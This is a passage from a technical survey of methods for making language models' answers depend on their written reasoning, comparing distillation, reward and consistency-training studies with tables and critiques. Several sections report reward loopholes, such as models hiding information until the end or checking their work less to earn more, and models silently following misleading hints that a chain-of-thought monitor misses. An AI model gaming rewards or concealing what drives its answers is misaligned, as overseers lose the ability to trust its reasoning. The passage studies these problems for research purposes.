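| No rationales | 58.7 | | 55.9 | |
| Rationales, ordinary loss | 59.5 | 18.8 | 56.7 | 17.0 |
| Question sometimes hidden | 59.6 | 20.4 | 57.6 | 18.8 |
| PINTO, hiding rationales only | 60.5 | 17.4 | 58.4 | 13.1 |
| PINTO, replacing tokens only | 60.4 | 22.5 | 58.1 | 18.0 |
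| PINTO, both | 61.7 | 24.2 | 58.9 | 18.0 |

Hiding the rationales without also replacing tokens lowered the faithfulness score below that of ordinary training on three of the four question sets, presumably because it gave the model practice at answering without a rationale. The full method scored highest on every set except OpenBookQA, where occasionally hiding the question scored slightly higher.

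In a stress test, Wang and colleagues gave the model rationales that GPT-NeoX had written for a different question with the same answer options. PINTO's accuracy fell by 2.6 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.6 on OpenBookQA, compared with 0.9 and 0.4 after ordinary training. They take the larger fall as a sign of greater faithfulness. But PINTO gets about 60% of questions right and loses under 3 points when its rationales concern another question, so it can't be relying on them very much. It did transfer a little better, beating ordinary training by 0.3 to 3.9 points in five tests where the model was trained on one question set and tested on another.

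Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, return to counterfactual answers and give the writing and the answering to separate models. Their method, FRODO, trains the writer with DPO. The preferred output is a correct chain from GPT-3, and the rejected output is a chain that leads to another answer or that is irrelevant. The answering model, which they call the reasoning module, minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

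- − log p(A | P, C), for the correct answer after the correct chain
- − log p(A′ | P, C′), for the wrong answer after the counterfactual chain
- max(0, 1 − [h(A | P, C) − h(A | P, C′)]), where h is the model's raw score for an answer before the softmax

The last loss is zero when the correct answer scores at least 1 higher with the correct chain than with the counterfactual chain. The printed version has a plus sign in place of the first minus, which is probably a misprint because it would train the model to do the reverse.

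With the 770-million-parameter T5-large, FRODO averaged 71.6% over four question sets, compared with 66.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on chains. The score fell by 3.1 points without the counterfactual loss, 2.8 without the margin loss, and 1.9 without DPO. DPO seems to have improved the chains only slightly. In a manual check of 100 chains, the share that was relevant rose from 74% to 77% on QuaRel, a set of questions about qualitative relationships, and from 54% to 59% on OpenBookQA.

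Paul and colleagues measure what they call robustness by replacing the correct chain with a counterfactual one from GPT-4 and recording how far accuracy falls. These are the results for T5-3B, in percentage points:

| Training | Fall on StrategyQA | Fall on QuaRel |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on chains | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 |
| FRODO without the counterfactual loss | 34.6 | 28.7 |
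| FRODO without the margin loss | 36.2 | 30.6 |

FRODO's accuracy fell the most, but it also started from a higher accuracy. Using chains from its own writer, it scored 82.1% on StrategyQA and 93.5% on QuaRel, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 65.1% and 84.2%. Relative to those scores, both models lost about 49% of their accuracy on StrategyQA and about a third on QuaRel. This comparison is rough because the robustness test used GPT-4's chains, which may give different starting accuracies. Still, much of FRODO's apparent gain in dependence could be due to its higher accuracy.

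The transfer results cover only accuracy. After training on OpenBookQA, FRODO scored 69.4% on StrategyQA, compared with 67.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. After training on QASC, FRODO scored 56.2% and ordinary fine-tuning 53.2%. These gains are hard to interpret because ordinary fine-tuning scored higher on StrategyQA after training on OpenBookQA than after training on StrategyQA itself (65.1%). On a test of causal judgement, where Paul and colleagues describe small models as nearly random, FRODO scored 53.2% and ordinary fine-tuning 51.0%.

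### Consistency in newer distilled models

SCOTT, PINTO and FRODO trained small models on rationales of a few sentences. Much current distillation instead trains a student model to copy long reasoning traces from models such as DeepSeek-R1, without counterfactual examples. Recent studies show that the answers of students trained this way can depend only weakly on their reasoning.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tried the reverse of SCOTT's method, changing the trace and keeping the answer. In one data set, they used fixed rules to build short traces that classified a question and cited the relevant fact. In another, the traces gave a wrong category and irrelevant facts, but the correct answer still followed. Accuracy on questions about overlapping events was:

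| Student | No traces (%) | Correct traces (%) | Incorrect traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |

The two smaller students did best when trained on incorrect traces, but on a set of Bing search questions, both did better with correct ones. When students were trained on incorrect traces, a χ² test found no significant link between whether a trace was correct and whether its answer was, with values of 0.34 and 2.93 against a threshold of 3.84. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the two are independent. A value of 2.93 is weak evidence for that, but this training would produce something close to independence, because it rewards the student for reaching the same answer whatever the trace contains.

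Other work has similar findings. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that student models can keep the benefit of distillation even when the rationales are shuffled. In the paper's own audit, a medical model gave better answers after distillation, but its individual reasoning steps were less reliable.

Student models learn to make their rationales and answers agree when teacher models write the training rationales to fit known answers. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), fine-tuning on such rationales raised agreement between rationale and decision by about 9 points over the starting model and beat reinforcement learning on the answer alone by 7 points. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) treats correct and incorrect rationales differently during training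 and filters out noisy examples. A language model judged that its students' rationales supported their answers more often than a baseline's did. Even when the two agree, a student may still have used a shortcut to reach its answer.

*Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) found that distilled reasoning models sometimes settle on one answer in the trace and then output another. These mismatches were generally rarer in larger students, whereas SCOTT's faithfulness scores were worse for larger students. Both findings can be true, since a larger student may be better at matching its answer to its reasoning and also better at answering without that reasoning.

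Measurements inside the network give less clear results. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen2.5 models of the same size, and scored how well the written trace matched an internal signal of the answer. The distilled models scored about the same at 7 billion parameters, 0.056 higher at 14 billion and 0.106 lower at 32 billion. Most of the gap at 32 billion came from one outlying benchmark.

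A teacher that knows the answer can also teach its students to argue backwards from it. In *JPO* (2026), which trains models to predict criminal judgments, an unconstrained teacher tended to start from the verdict and justify it. To test the students, the experimenters edited the facts of 500 cases and checked whether the cited law, charge or sentence changed in the legally expected direction. Students made the expected change 60% of the time when the teacher could argue backwards and 83% of the time when the prompt required forward reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning without *JPO*'s later reinforcement learning reached 61%. Because the edits changed the facts, a student could also have passed by predicting the sentence directly from them.

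*Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes a test closer to SCOTT's refinement test. The new test gives a student part of a correct solution and measures how often the student reaches the right answer from there, which indicates whether it can use that line of reasoning.

### What the markers might teach

SCOTT's markers open a loophole. Suppose a student knows the correct answer to a yes/no question. It can give that answer when it sees [Factual] and the opposite when it sees [Counterfactual], and fit both examples perfectly without reading either rationale. With more options the marker only rules out the correct answer, so the student would still have to guess among the wrong ones. The lowest average loss on the two answers for a student that ignores the rationale is:

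| Number of options | SCOTT's question sets | Without markers | With markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | StrategyQA, CREAK | 1.39 | 0 |
| 5 | CommonsenseQA | 2.77 | 1.39 |
| 8 | QASC | 3.33 | 1.95 |

On half of the question sets, the markers therefore remove the pressure that counterfactual training is supposed to create. Even where the pressure remains, the student could learn to follow rationales only when it sees [Counterfactual] and answer as before in normal use.

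SCOTT's results are evidence against the worst version of this. Counterfactual training made students more sensitive to damaged rationales on CREAK, a true/false dataset where the loophole is complete. If these tests used the [Factual] marker, as normal use would, some effect of training on the marked examples carried over. But one edit used random tokens, which could disrupt the student just because they are unusual, and the other supplied rationales for correct answers. The direct test would be to give the student a coherent argument for a wrong answer under the [Factual] marker, and neither edit did this. SCOTT also doesn't compare its students with ones trained without markers.

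The method doesn't seem to need the markers. FRODO trains its answering model without them, and removing its counterfactual loss reduced the fall in accuracy on StrategyQA from 39.9 to 34.6 points. *CASE*, which reuses counterfactual rationales without a marker, also made models follow them more often. A developer could drop the markers and lose little except the signal to the student that some of the answers are wrong.

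### When the reasoning is wrong

Training the student to say yes because gentle exercise eases back pain teaches it to accept an argument without checking it, and dropping the markers makes this problem more serious. If the student later writes a bad rationale, or someone inserts one, its answer will probably be wrong too.

When a model's answer follows its stated reasoning, a reader can find the mistake behind a wrong answer in the text. But training for this may reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues found no clear loss in their own experiments, but in Paul and colleagues' comparison, SCOTT scored 61.5% on StrategyQA and 65.0% on QASC, while ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning chains scored 65.1% and 72.0% with a student of the same size. The rationales may have come from different teachers, so counterfactual training may not be the cause of the gap.

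The usual tests can't distinguish healthy dependence on a rationale from gullibility, because both lower accuracy when the rationale is wrong. Paul and colleagues had this problem with GPT-4, which changed its answer only 30% of the time when they gave it counterfactual chains. On grade-school maths, their measure of the chain's effect was 21 for GPT-4 and 56 for ChatGPT, although GPT-4 was more accurate. The outputs showed that GPT-4 treated the altered steps as mistakes and then wrote correct ones. Its answer may have depended entirely on those correct steps, but the test counted not following the altered ones as unfaithfulness.

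Some counterfactual chains don't support the answer that the test counts as correct. In one question, Paul and colleagues ask whether a wandering albatross could fly from Bucharest to New York without a rest. The correct answer is yes, because the distance is about 7,700 kilometres and the bird can cover 15,000. According to the counterfactual chain, the albatross couldn't make the trip if the distance were more than 15,000 kilometres. That is true, but it gives no reason to change the answer. GPT-4 and ChatGPT switched to no and were marked right, while Llama-3-70B kept to yes and was marked wrong.

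FRODO's figures don't establish how readily its training makes a model follow a wrong chain of reasoning. Its accuracy fell by more points than that of ordinary fine-tuning when the chain was counterfactual. But if FRODO was about as accurate with GPT-4's correct chains as with its own, it would still have answered about 42% of StrategyQA questions correctly with the altered chains, against 33% for ordinary fine-tuning. A model that followed every altered chain would score close to zero on yes/no questions.

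PINTO avoids teaching wrong answers, but its small losses in the stress test suggest that it also teaches less dependence on the rationale. A model could in principle depend on its reasoning and still use judgement, by noticing a bad step, saying so in its reasoning and answering from the corrected version. SCOTT's counterfactual examples prevent this because the answer must come immediately after the flawed rationale. Letting the model keep writing after an altered step, as *LIFT* (2025) does when it builds training data from single-step interventions, would at least show whether the model caught the error or ignored the text.

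## Rewarding reasoning for its causal effect on the answer

Training on altered rationales requires a teacher to write them first. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own attempts, so a developer can measure how much each attempt's reasoning affected its answer and reward that effect. With only an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so the reasoning in a correct attempt becomes more probable whether or not it affected the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which a Llama model was trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle similar to sudoku, and its reasoning shrank to "reasoning process here", the placeholder text in its instructions.

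### What outcome training does to the reasoning

They track two scores during training. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is a finer version of early answering. It cuts the chain after k tokens and records pₖ, the model's probability for the answer it eventually gave. It then compares pₖ with p_T, the probability after all T tokens:

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, then

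JS(a, b) = h((a + b)/2) − ½ h(a) − ½ h(b),

which is 0 if a and b are equal and can't exceed 1 bit. For the early and late deciders described earlier, with a cut after each sentence instead of each token, CIR is about 0.01 and 0.24.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) uses a separate verifier, GPT-4o mini. A program deletes any exact copy of the answer from the reasoning chain, and the verifier derives an answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Despite its name, SR is closer to a test of completeness, because it measures whether the question adds anything to the reasoning. As printed, the formula would also give 1 if the verifier replied "no answer found" both times. Vague chains scored close to zero, so the software presumably didn't count those matches.

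The main experiments train Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles whose answers a program can check. CIR fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. SR fell on 17. For example, on a task that applies a list of operations to a matrix, the model became more accurate while its reasoning became a plan that didn't compute the intermediate matrices. Tasks that started with high scores tended to end with them (the rank correlation was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR).

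A low CIR could mean that the cuts failed to detect real dependence, so Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues also trained models to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the models without reasoning did about 5 points better on average. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned did 18 points better. This comparison strongly supports the scores because it tests the value of the reasoning without editing any text.

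Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the other tasks. On the hardest problems in the MATH collection, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. An outcome reward therefore seems to produce useful reasoning when the model can't do well without it, but not reliably otherwise.

### When outcome training helps by itself

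In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that the same kind of training often made reasoning easier to monitor. They added hints to questions and had a second model, the monitor, read each chain of reasoning and judge whether the hint affected the answer. Their score is the monitor's accuracy when the hint affected the answer, multiplied by its accuracy when the hint did not.

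They trained Qwen3-4B and a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and correct format. The table shows the change in score, averaged over the two models. The first column of changes is the best score in the first 300 steps minus the starting score, and the second is any further change by step 800.

| Training data | Steps 0–300 | Steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
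| Everything | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Everything except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Maths | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Picking the best of several checkpoints makes the early gains look larger than they are, because even a score that only fluctuated would show a gain. The differences between rows are still informative. Training on instruction data helped even when it came last. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score peaked at 0.420 without instruction data and at 0.566 with a final stage of it. Training Qwen3-4B on science slightly lowered its score on science questions.

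These results are compatible with the falls in CIR and SR, partly because monitorability in this sense is mostly disclosure, while CIR measures dependence. Xiong and colleagues found that scores rose as the models' outputs became less varied and as attention to the prompt increased from both the reasoning and the answer. Attention from the answer to the reasoning was, if anything, lower in the checkpoints with high scores. Some of that is automatic, because more attention to the prompt leaves less for everything else, but it still gives no reason to think that the models relied more on their reasoning. A direct test, which swaps the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes to match, agreed well with the monitor's scores for Qwen3-4B and less consistently for the smaller model. However, a model can pass that test by copying the last line of the reasoning.

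The starting models also differed. Xiong and colleagues began with models that had already learned to write long reasoning from examples, while Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues began with ordinary instruction-tuned models. The next experiment shows that a few examples change the outcome.

### Examples first, or a reward for the score

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero. They asked a stronger model, o3-mini, to solve some of the problems step by step as if teaching a student, and fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model on the reasoning without the final answers. Then they ran the usual outcome training.

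| Examples used first | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Two examples can't teach a model much about a puzzle, so they probably mainly showed it what working through the steps looks like. Outcome training could then reinforce useful reasoning. Accuracy also rose with more examples, from about 30% with none to between 50% and 63% in the larger settings. Part of the rise in SR is by design, because o3-mini was prompted to make sure a verifier could reach the same answer.

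The alternative needs no examples. It adds one of the scores to the outcome reward,

R = 1[A = Y] + α · SR or R = 1[A = Y] + β · CIR,

where Y is the correct answer and both weights are 1 in the preferred setting. (Some tasks give partial credit in place of the 0 or 1.) To save computation, the CIR reward uses ten cuts instead of one per token. Both scores rose, and each reward also tended to raise the score it didn't target, which is better evidence than a rise in the score being rewarded. Accuracy ended close to that of outcome training alone, including in three further runs with the CIR reward. The cost of calling the verifier ruled out repeat runs for SR.

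A model could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, as the writer in a bottleneck could. To check for this, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues deleted paraphrases of the question from the reasoning and rescored it. They still found an improvement.

They also found that the rewarded chains contained concrete steps and calculations more often, but such steps don't always contain real reasoning. In one of their examples, the model has to find the fewest swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. After training with the CIR reward, it writes that it will fill two lists, produces about forty arbitrary-looking numbers, and gives 557 as the answer. Neither the model nor a reader could predict 557 from the earlier text, so cutting the chain off at any earlier point would change the answer, and CIR should be high.

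### Replacing one step at a time

Cutting a chain removes everything after the cut, whereas *FRIT* (Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues, 2025) alters a single step and lets the model continue. *LIFT*, mentioned earlier, is a later version of the same paper with a revised method, although Sun and colleagues cite the work under its first title.

Both versions draw replacements from a store of 350,000 facts, of which 100,000 are simple sums. A program finds a group of facts related to the step, picks one, and has the model rewrite it in the style of the original step. In the 2025 version, a step counts as important if replacing it changes the final answer. The program checks the steps in order, and when it finds an unimportant one, it deletes that step and everything after it and has the model write a new ending that reaches the same answer. DPO then uses the new chain as the preferred example and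 the original chain, with one random step replaced by an irrelevant fact, as the rejected example.

The average share of important steps rose from 63.2% to 66.6% for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, and from 32.9% to 33.6% for Qwen3-8B, where the standard error after training was 5 points. Accuracy rose by 7.6 and 4.6 points, respectively. The weak gain in dependence is unsurprising, because DPO can use any difference between the two chains, and the irrelevant fact is an easy one to detect. Avoiding irrelevant remarks might improve accuracy without making the answer depend more on the rest of the reasoning. Unlike in ordinary preference training, the labels also go out of date as training proceeds, because whether a step is important depends on the model's current weights. Swaroop and colleagues generate new pairs before each of the three rounds to limit this.

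The later version replaces the yes-or-no test with a score for each step i,

sᵢ = log p(A | P, C) − log p(A | P, C⁽ⁱ⁾),

where C⁽ⁱ⁾ is the chain with step i replaced and the rest rewritten by the model. A score of 1.33 means that the probability of the original answer fell to about a quarter of its former value. The program keeps altered chains with high scores and drops DPO in favour of supervised fine-tuning on them, with an adjustable weight on giving the correct answer. On GSM8K, that weight had a large effect:

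| Weight on the answer | Mistral-7B: mean score | Accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B: mean score | Accuracy (%) | Qwen3-4B: mean score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.29 | 24.1 | 3.14 | 39.2 | 1.40 | 76.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 43.3 | 1.81 | 81.7 | 1.36 | 85.8 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 40.8 | 1.33 | 86.7 | 1.12 | 90.0 |

Swaroop and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and accuracy that developers can set to suit their needs, but it may instead be a flaw in the score. When a model corrects an inserted false statement, the probability of the original answer hardly changes, so the step scores close to zero. The training set then excludes such chains, along with those in which the model ignored the statement for no good reason, leaving mostly chains in which the false statement affected the answer. The same problem affected GPT-4's results in Paul and colleagues' tests, but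 there it only distorted a measurement, whereas here it makes training favour models that don't check their work.

One example from Swaroop and colleagues asks whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of rave music, at a funeral. The question explains that raves are energetic and funerals are somber. Before training, replacing any of the model's four reasoning steps had no effect on its answer. After training, replacing any of its three steps cut the probability of the correct answer to about a twentieth. Swaroop and colleagues present this as an improvement, but a careful reader would have kept the answer, because the question had not changed. The scores for the three steps are also nearly identical, at 2.98, 3.06 and 3.02, which may mean that any out-of-place sentence would have been equally disruptive.

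Generating 1,000 training examples took about a day on one processor for the two larger models, compared with ten minutes for the fine-tuning itself.

### Scrambling the order of the steps

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *CRoS* that cutting a reasoning chain and inserting errors into it both change its content, so a high score may show that the model noticed missing or false information, not that it followed the reasoning. Their method keeps every line and changes only the order.

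The program treats each line as a step and draws two random orders. It measures how far each differs from the original with Kendall's τ, the number of pairs of lines still in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. It looks for orders with a τ of 0.3 or less, and leaves out chains with fewer than four lines. Writing ℓ(C) for the average log-probability per token of the attempt's final answer, given the question and the chain C, the score is

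F = ℓ(C) − ½ [ℓ(C₁) + ℓ(C₂)],

where C₁ and C₂ are the scrambled chains. The probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model before training.

Here is an invented example. The task is to start with 5, double it, subtract 3 and square the result, and the chain is:

1. Start with 5.
2. Double it: 10.
3. Subtract 3: 7.
4. Square it: 49.

The first scramble has the order 3, 1, 4, 2. Three of its six pairs are still in order, so τ is 0. The second is 4, 2, 3, 1, with one pair in order and five reversed, so τ is −0.67. Both qualify. Suppose the frozen model gives the answer 49 a probability of 0.9 after the original chain, 0.5 after the first scramble and 0.3 after the second. The logarithms are −0.11, −0.69 and −1.20, so

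F = −0.11 − ½ (−0.69 − 1.20) ≈ 0.84.

Raw values of F aren't comparable between questions, because the frozen model is more confident about some than about others. The reward therefore depends on an attempt's rank among the n correct attempts at the same question, counting up from the lowest F:

ρ = 2(rank − 1)/(n − 1) − 1.

A correct attempt earns 1 + 0.3ρ and an incorrect one earns 0. Every attempt with the right format also gets 0.2, left out here. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and four are correct:

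| Attempt | F | Rank | ρ | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, the chain above | 0.84 | 4 | +1 | 1.3 | +1.53 |
| Correct | 0.40 | 3 | +0.33 | 1.1 | +1.14 |
| Correct | 0.15 | 2 | −0.33 | 0.9 | +0.76 |
| Correct, with 49 in every line | 0.01 | 1 | −1 | 0.7 | +0.38 |
| Four incorrect attempts | | | | 0 | −0.95 |

Even the lowest-ranked correct attempt earns a much higher reward than an incorrect one, so the model can't gain by giving up accuracy for a higher F. But when all eight attempts are correct, their rewards differ only in the 0.3ρ term, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.3. The ranking then determines the whole training signal, however small the differences in F. This might be why accuracy hardly changed when Yu, Chen and colleagues raised the weight from 0.3 to 1.0 for the two rival rewards they tried this on.

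### Results against the other rewards

They trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle, one about family and work relationships and one about filling a grid to match given sums. They compared their method with the outcome reward alone and with the outcome reward combined with one of early answering, CIR, adding mistakes or SR. The first accuracy column below covers 100 questions from each of five unseen logic and game datasets, and the second covers 500 from each. The last two columns show how often the model followed a misleading hint, and how often its reasoning acknowledged the hint in those cases.

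| Reward | Accuracy, 100 each (%) | Accuracy, 500 each (%) | Followed hint (%) | Acknowledged hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.0 | 35.9 | 10.6 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 41.8 | 43.6 | 13.9 | 18.8 |
| Early answering | 34.2 | 34.3 | 15.4 | 4.8 |
| CIR | 34.2 | 35.4 | 19.1 | 10.7 |
| Adding mistakes | 43.0 | 41.9 | 15.9 | 16.1 |
| SR | 43.8 | 40.6 | 10.6 | 13.3 |
| CRoS | 46.8 | 44.9 | 21.8 | 34.0 |

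In the headline comparison, CRoS scores 46.8% and SR, the next-best method, scores 43.8%. With more questions, SR falls to 40.6% and the outcome reward becomes next best, 1.3 points behind CRoS, which is about the size of the sampling error. CRoS also led by 2.0 points at the default difficulty with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, so it probably helps accuracy a little.

The result for hints is clearer. Yu, Chen and colleagues report that CRoS raised acknowledgement of hints from 20.2% in the untrained model to 34.0%, while every other reward lowered it. Under a stricter check, which required the reasoning to name the hint or its source, the rates were 26.0% for CRoS and 13.3% for the outcome reward.

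But the trained model also followed hints about twice as often. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of how often the model silently followed the hint: about 8% of cases before training, 11% after outcome training and 14% after CRoS. After CRoS, a monitor would catch a larger share of the misled answers but also miss more of them in total. CRoS also made the model less willing to decline questions that have no good answer. On one benchmark, its refusal rate fell from 70.2% to 64.9%, the lowest of all the rewards. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that relies on its reasoning will be swayed by whatever enters that reasoning, and that this may be an inherent drawback.

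In one example, the question is to find the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips, and a block of metadata contains a wrong answer. The model trained on adding mistakes writes the right product and then gives the metadata's figure as the result. The CRoS model's reasoning is more honest. It calculates the correct value, 0.234375, and notes that the metadata contains 0.24609375, but it then answers with the metadata's figure, contradicting its own calculation.

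### Why CIR did well in one study and badly in another

Gemma was less accurate on unseen datasets after training with CIR or early answering than before. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from CIR, but they tested each model on the kind of task it had trained on. The two studies agree on that measure. On new examples of its two training puzzles, Gemma scored 32.5% with CIR and 34.5% with the outcome reward alone, up from 2.0% before training.

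The results also depended on the training data and the use of ranks. When Yu, Chen and colleagues trained only on the grid puzzle, the CIR reward reached 43.4% on the unseen datasets, ahead of the outcome reward at 39.2% and just behind CRoS at 45.0%. The main comparison used ranks for CRoS but not for CIR. With the same ranking and weight as CRoS, CIR scored 39.4%, above the untrained model. CRoS without ranking scored 41.2%, slightly below the outcome reward in the main comparison. CRoS still beat CIR when both used ranks, so the scrambling also contributes to its score.

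The CIR reward's effect on the reasoning is more worrying than the accuracy figures. In the main experiment, chains averaged 316 tokens with CIR and 350 with early answering, compared with 1,890 with the outcome reward. Another model classified only 30% of the CIR chains and 27% of the early-answering chains as explicitly deriving the answer, compared with 74% of the CRoS chains.

If the late decider's first three sentences said nothing useful, its probability for the final answer would stay at 0.20 until the last sentence, and CIR would rise from 0.24 to 0.39. A model can therefore get a higher reward by holding back information until the end, or by leaving so little in the chain that the answer is partly a guess. Adding SR to the reward discourages this, because the verifier needs useful information in the chain. Combining CIR with SR brought the average length back to 1,376 tokens and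 accuracy back to 38.2%.

The reward based on adding mistakes to the reasoning has a different loophole, the same one as in *LIFT*. A model that double-checks its reasoning will catch the planted error and lose the reward, so it can earn more by checking less. After training with this reward, 12% of chains contained words such as "wait" or "actually", compared with 18% after training with the outcome reward. On a number puzzle that requires trying out combinations, the share of steps that tried a calculation fell from 80% to 31%.

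### Is scrambling a better test?

CRoS avoids these loopholes because it neither removes information nor plants errors. To support it, Yu, Chen and colleagues varied where in a chain they inserted a sentence that reveals the answer. Depending on the position, the early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, the adding-mistakes score from 0.36 to 0.54, and CRoS from 0.07 to 0.12. They take the narrow range of CRoS as a sign that it is a better metric. But the scores are on different scales, and CRoS varied more relative to its size than the adding-mistakes score did. It is also reasonable for the early-answering score to depend on the position, because a model that sees the answer in the first line doesn't need the rest of the chain to give it.

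Scrambling also moves the last line, from which models tend to copy their answers. In the invented example, the two scrambled chains end with 10 and with 5. A model that only copies the final number would therefore lose confidence in 49, and the chain would get a high score. Scrambling every line except the last would distinguish copying from following the steps.

Order is also a poor guide when the steps don't depend on one another. To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, a model needs both bands' formation dates, but it can look them up in either order. Its answer could depend entirely on both lines and still get an F close to zero. If every attempt at a question has this form, their ranks reflect random differences, which GRPO's standardisation can magnify. The training puzzles mostly avoid this problem because later steps build on earlier ones. On questions that require collecting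 facts, the reward might teach a model to write chains that look sequential.

The most serious limitation is the frozen copy. It prevents the model from raising its score by changing how it reads, much as a frozen reader does in a bottleneck, but it also means that F measures how much the old model's answer depends on the chain. Gemma solved only 2% of its training puzzles before training, so the frozen copy depends heavily on the reasoning. The trained model solves about a third of them and may have learned to get some answers directly from the question. If so, it would still earn the full reward for chains that the old model needs. CIR and early answering avoid this problem because they test the model being trained.

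Yu, Chen and colleagues did not test whether CRoS makes a model's answers depend more on its reasoning, which is the purpose of the reward. They could have done so by cutting or scrambling the trained models' reasoning chains and checking whether those models changed their own answers. Their experiments measure accuracy, the judged quality of the reasoning, acknowledgement of hints, and refusals. The trained models acknowledge hints more often, which is a real gain in disclosure but doesn't show that their answers depend more on their reasoning. Rewarding each step for being correct wouldn't show this either, since a model can write correct steps that its answer never uses.

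## Training for the same reasoning with and without a biasing hint

A hint can bias the reasoning itself, as in the professor example, and making the answer follow that reasoning doesn't remove the bias. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to write the same reasoning whether or not the hint is there.

### How the method works

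Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) has three steps:

1. Give the model a question without any hint, ask it to think step by step, and keep the reasoning and answer it produces.
2. Pick one of the answer options at random and add text to the prompt in which the user suggests that option.
3. Fine-tune the model to respond to the hinted prompt with the reasoning and answer from step 1.

One of their examples is a question about how oil spills affect the nutrients available to plants:

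| | Prompt | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sample | Question only | Oil spills usually reduce the available nutrients | (A) |
| Hinted response before training | Question, and the user suggests (B) | Oil can break down, which leaves plants with more nutrients overall | (B) |
| Training pair | Question, and the user suggests (B) | Oil spills usually reduce the available nutrients | (A) |

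The training doesn't use the second row, which only shows the problem. *CASE* also trained on prompts with a professor's hint, but only on the answer. BCT trains the model on the reasoning too, so it addresses the slanted argument directly.

Write P for the clean prompt, P′ for the hinted one, p₀ for the original model and p for the model in training. The loss is

E[ −log p(C, A | P′) ], with C, A ~ p₀(· | P).

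The loss is lowest when p(C, A | P′) equals p₀(C, A | P) for every chain and answer, meaning the model responds to the hinted prompt exactly as it responded to the clean one before training. The loss doesn't depend on the correct answer, so if the clean reasoning is wrong, the pair teaches the model to make the same mistake when the hint is present. This doesn't improve accuracy, but it still trains the model not to let the hint change its response. Such pairs are common, since GPT-3.5 got only 58.6% of the training questions from BIG-Bench Hard right.

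Choosing the hinted option at random matters for the same reason. If the hints always named wrong answers, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, and building the data would require knowing the correct answers.

### Nine biases and a control

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 of these pairs, half with reasoning and half with only an answer. They added 10,000 ordinary instructions with GPT-3.5's own responses so that the model would keep following instructions. The only bias in training was the suggested answer, which they worded in 64 ways and placed at different points in the prompt. They then tested the model on other question sets and on eight biases absent from training.

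Fine-tuning a model on its own outputs could change how it responds to hints even if the training data contains no hints. To measure this effect, the experiment included a control model trained on the same amount of text, made up of clean prompts paired with the same kind of clean responses.

The main measure, the biased reasoning rate, is how often the model chooses a particular wrong option when the prompt biases it toward that option, minus how often it chooses the same option on a clean prompt. When the prompt suggested a wrong answer, GPT-3.5 chose it 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% on the clean prompt, for a rate of 23%. For "Are you sure?" and option order, the rate is how often the model changes its answer.

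| Bias | What the prompt contains | Untrained (%) | Control (%) | BCT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | The user suggests an option | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Are you sure? | The user questions a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Post hoc | The model appears to have already given a wrong answer | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Wrong example | The same question appears earlier with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
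| Wrong argument | An argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black squares | A square marks the right answers in the examples, then a wrong option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
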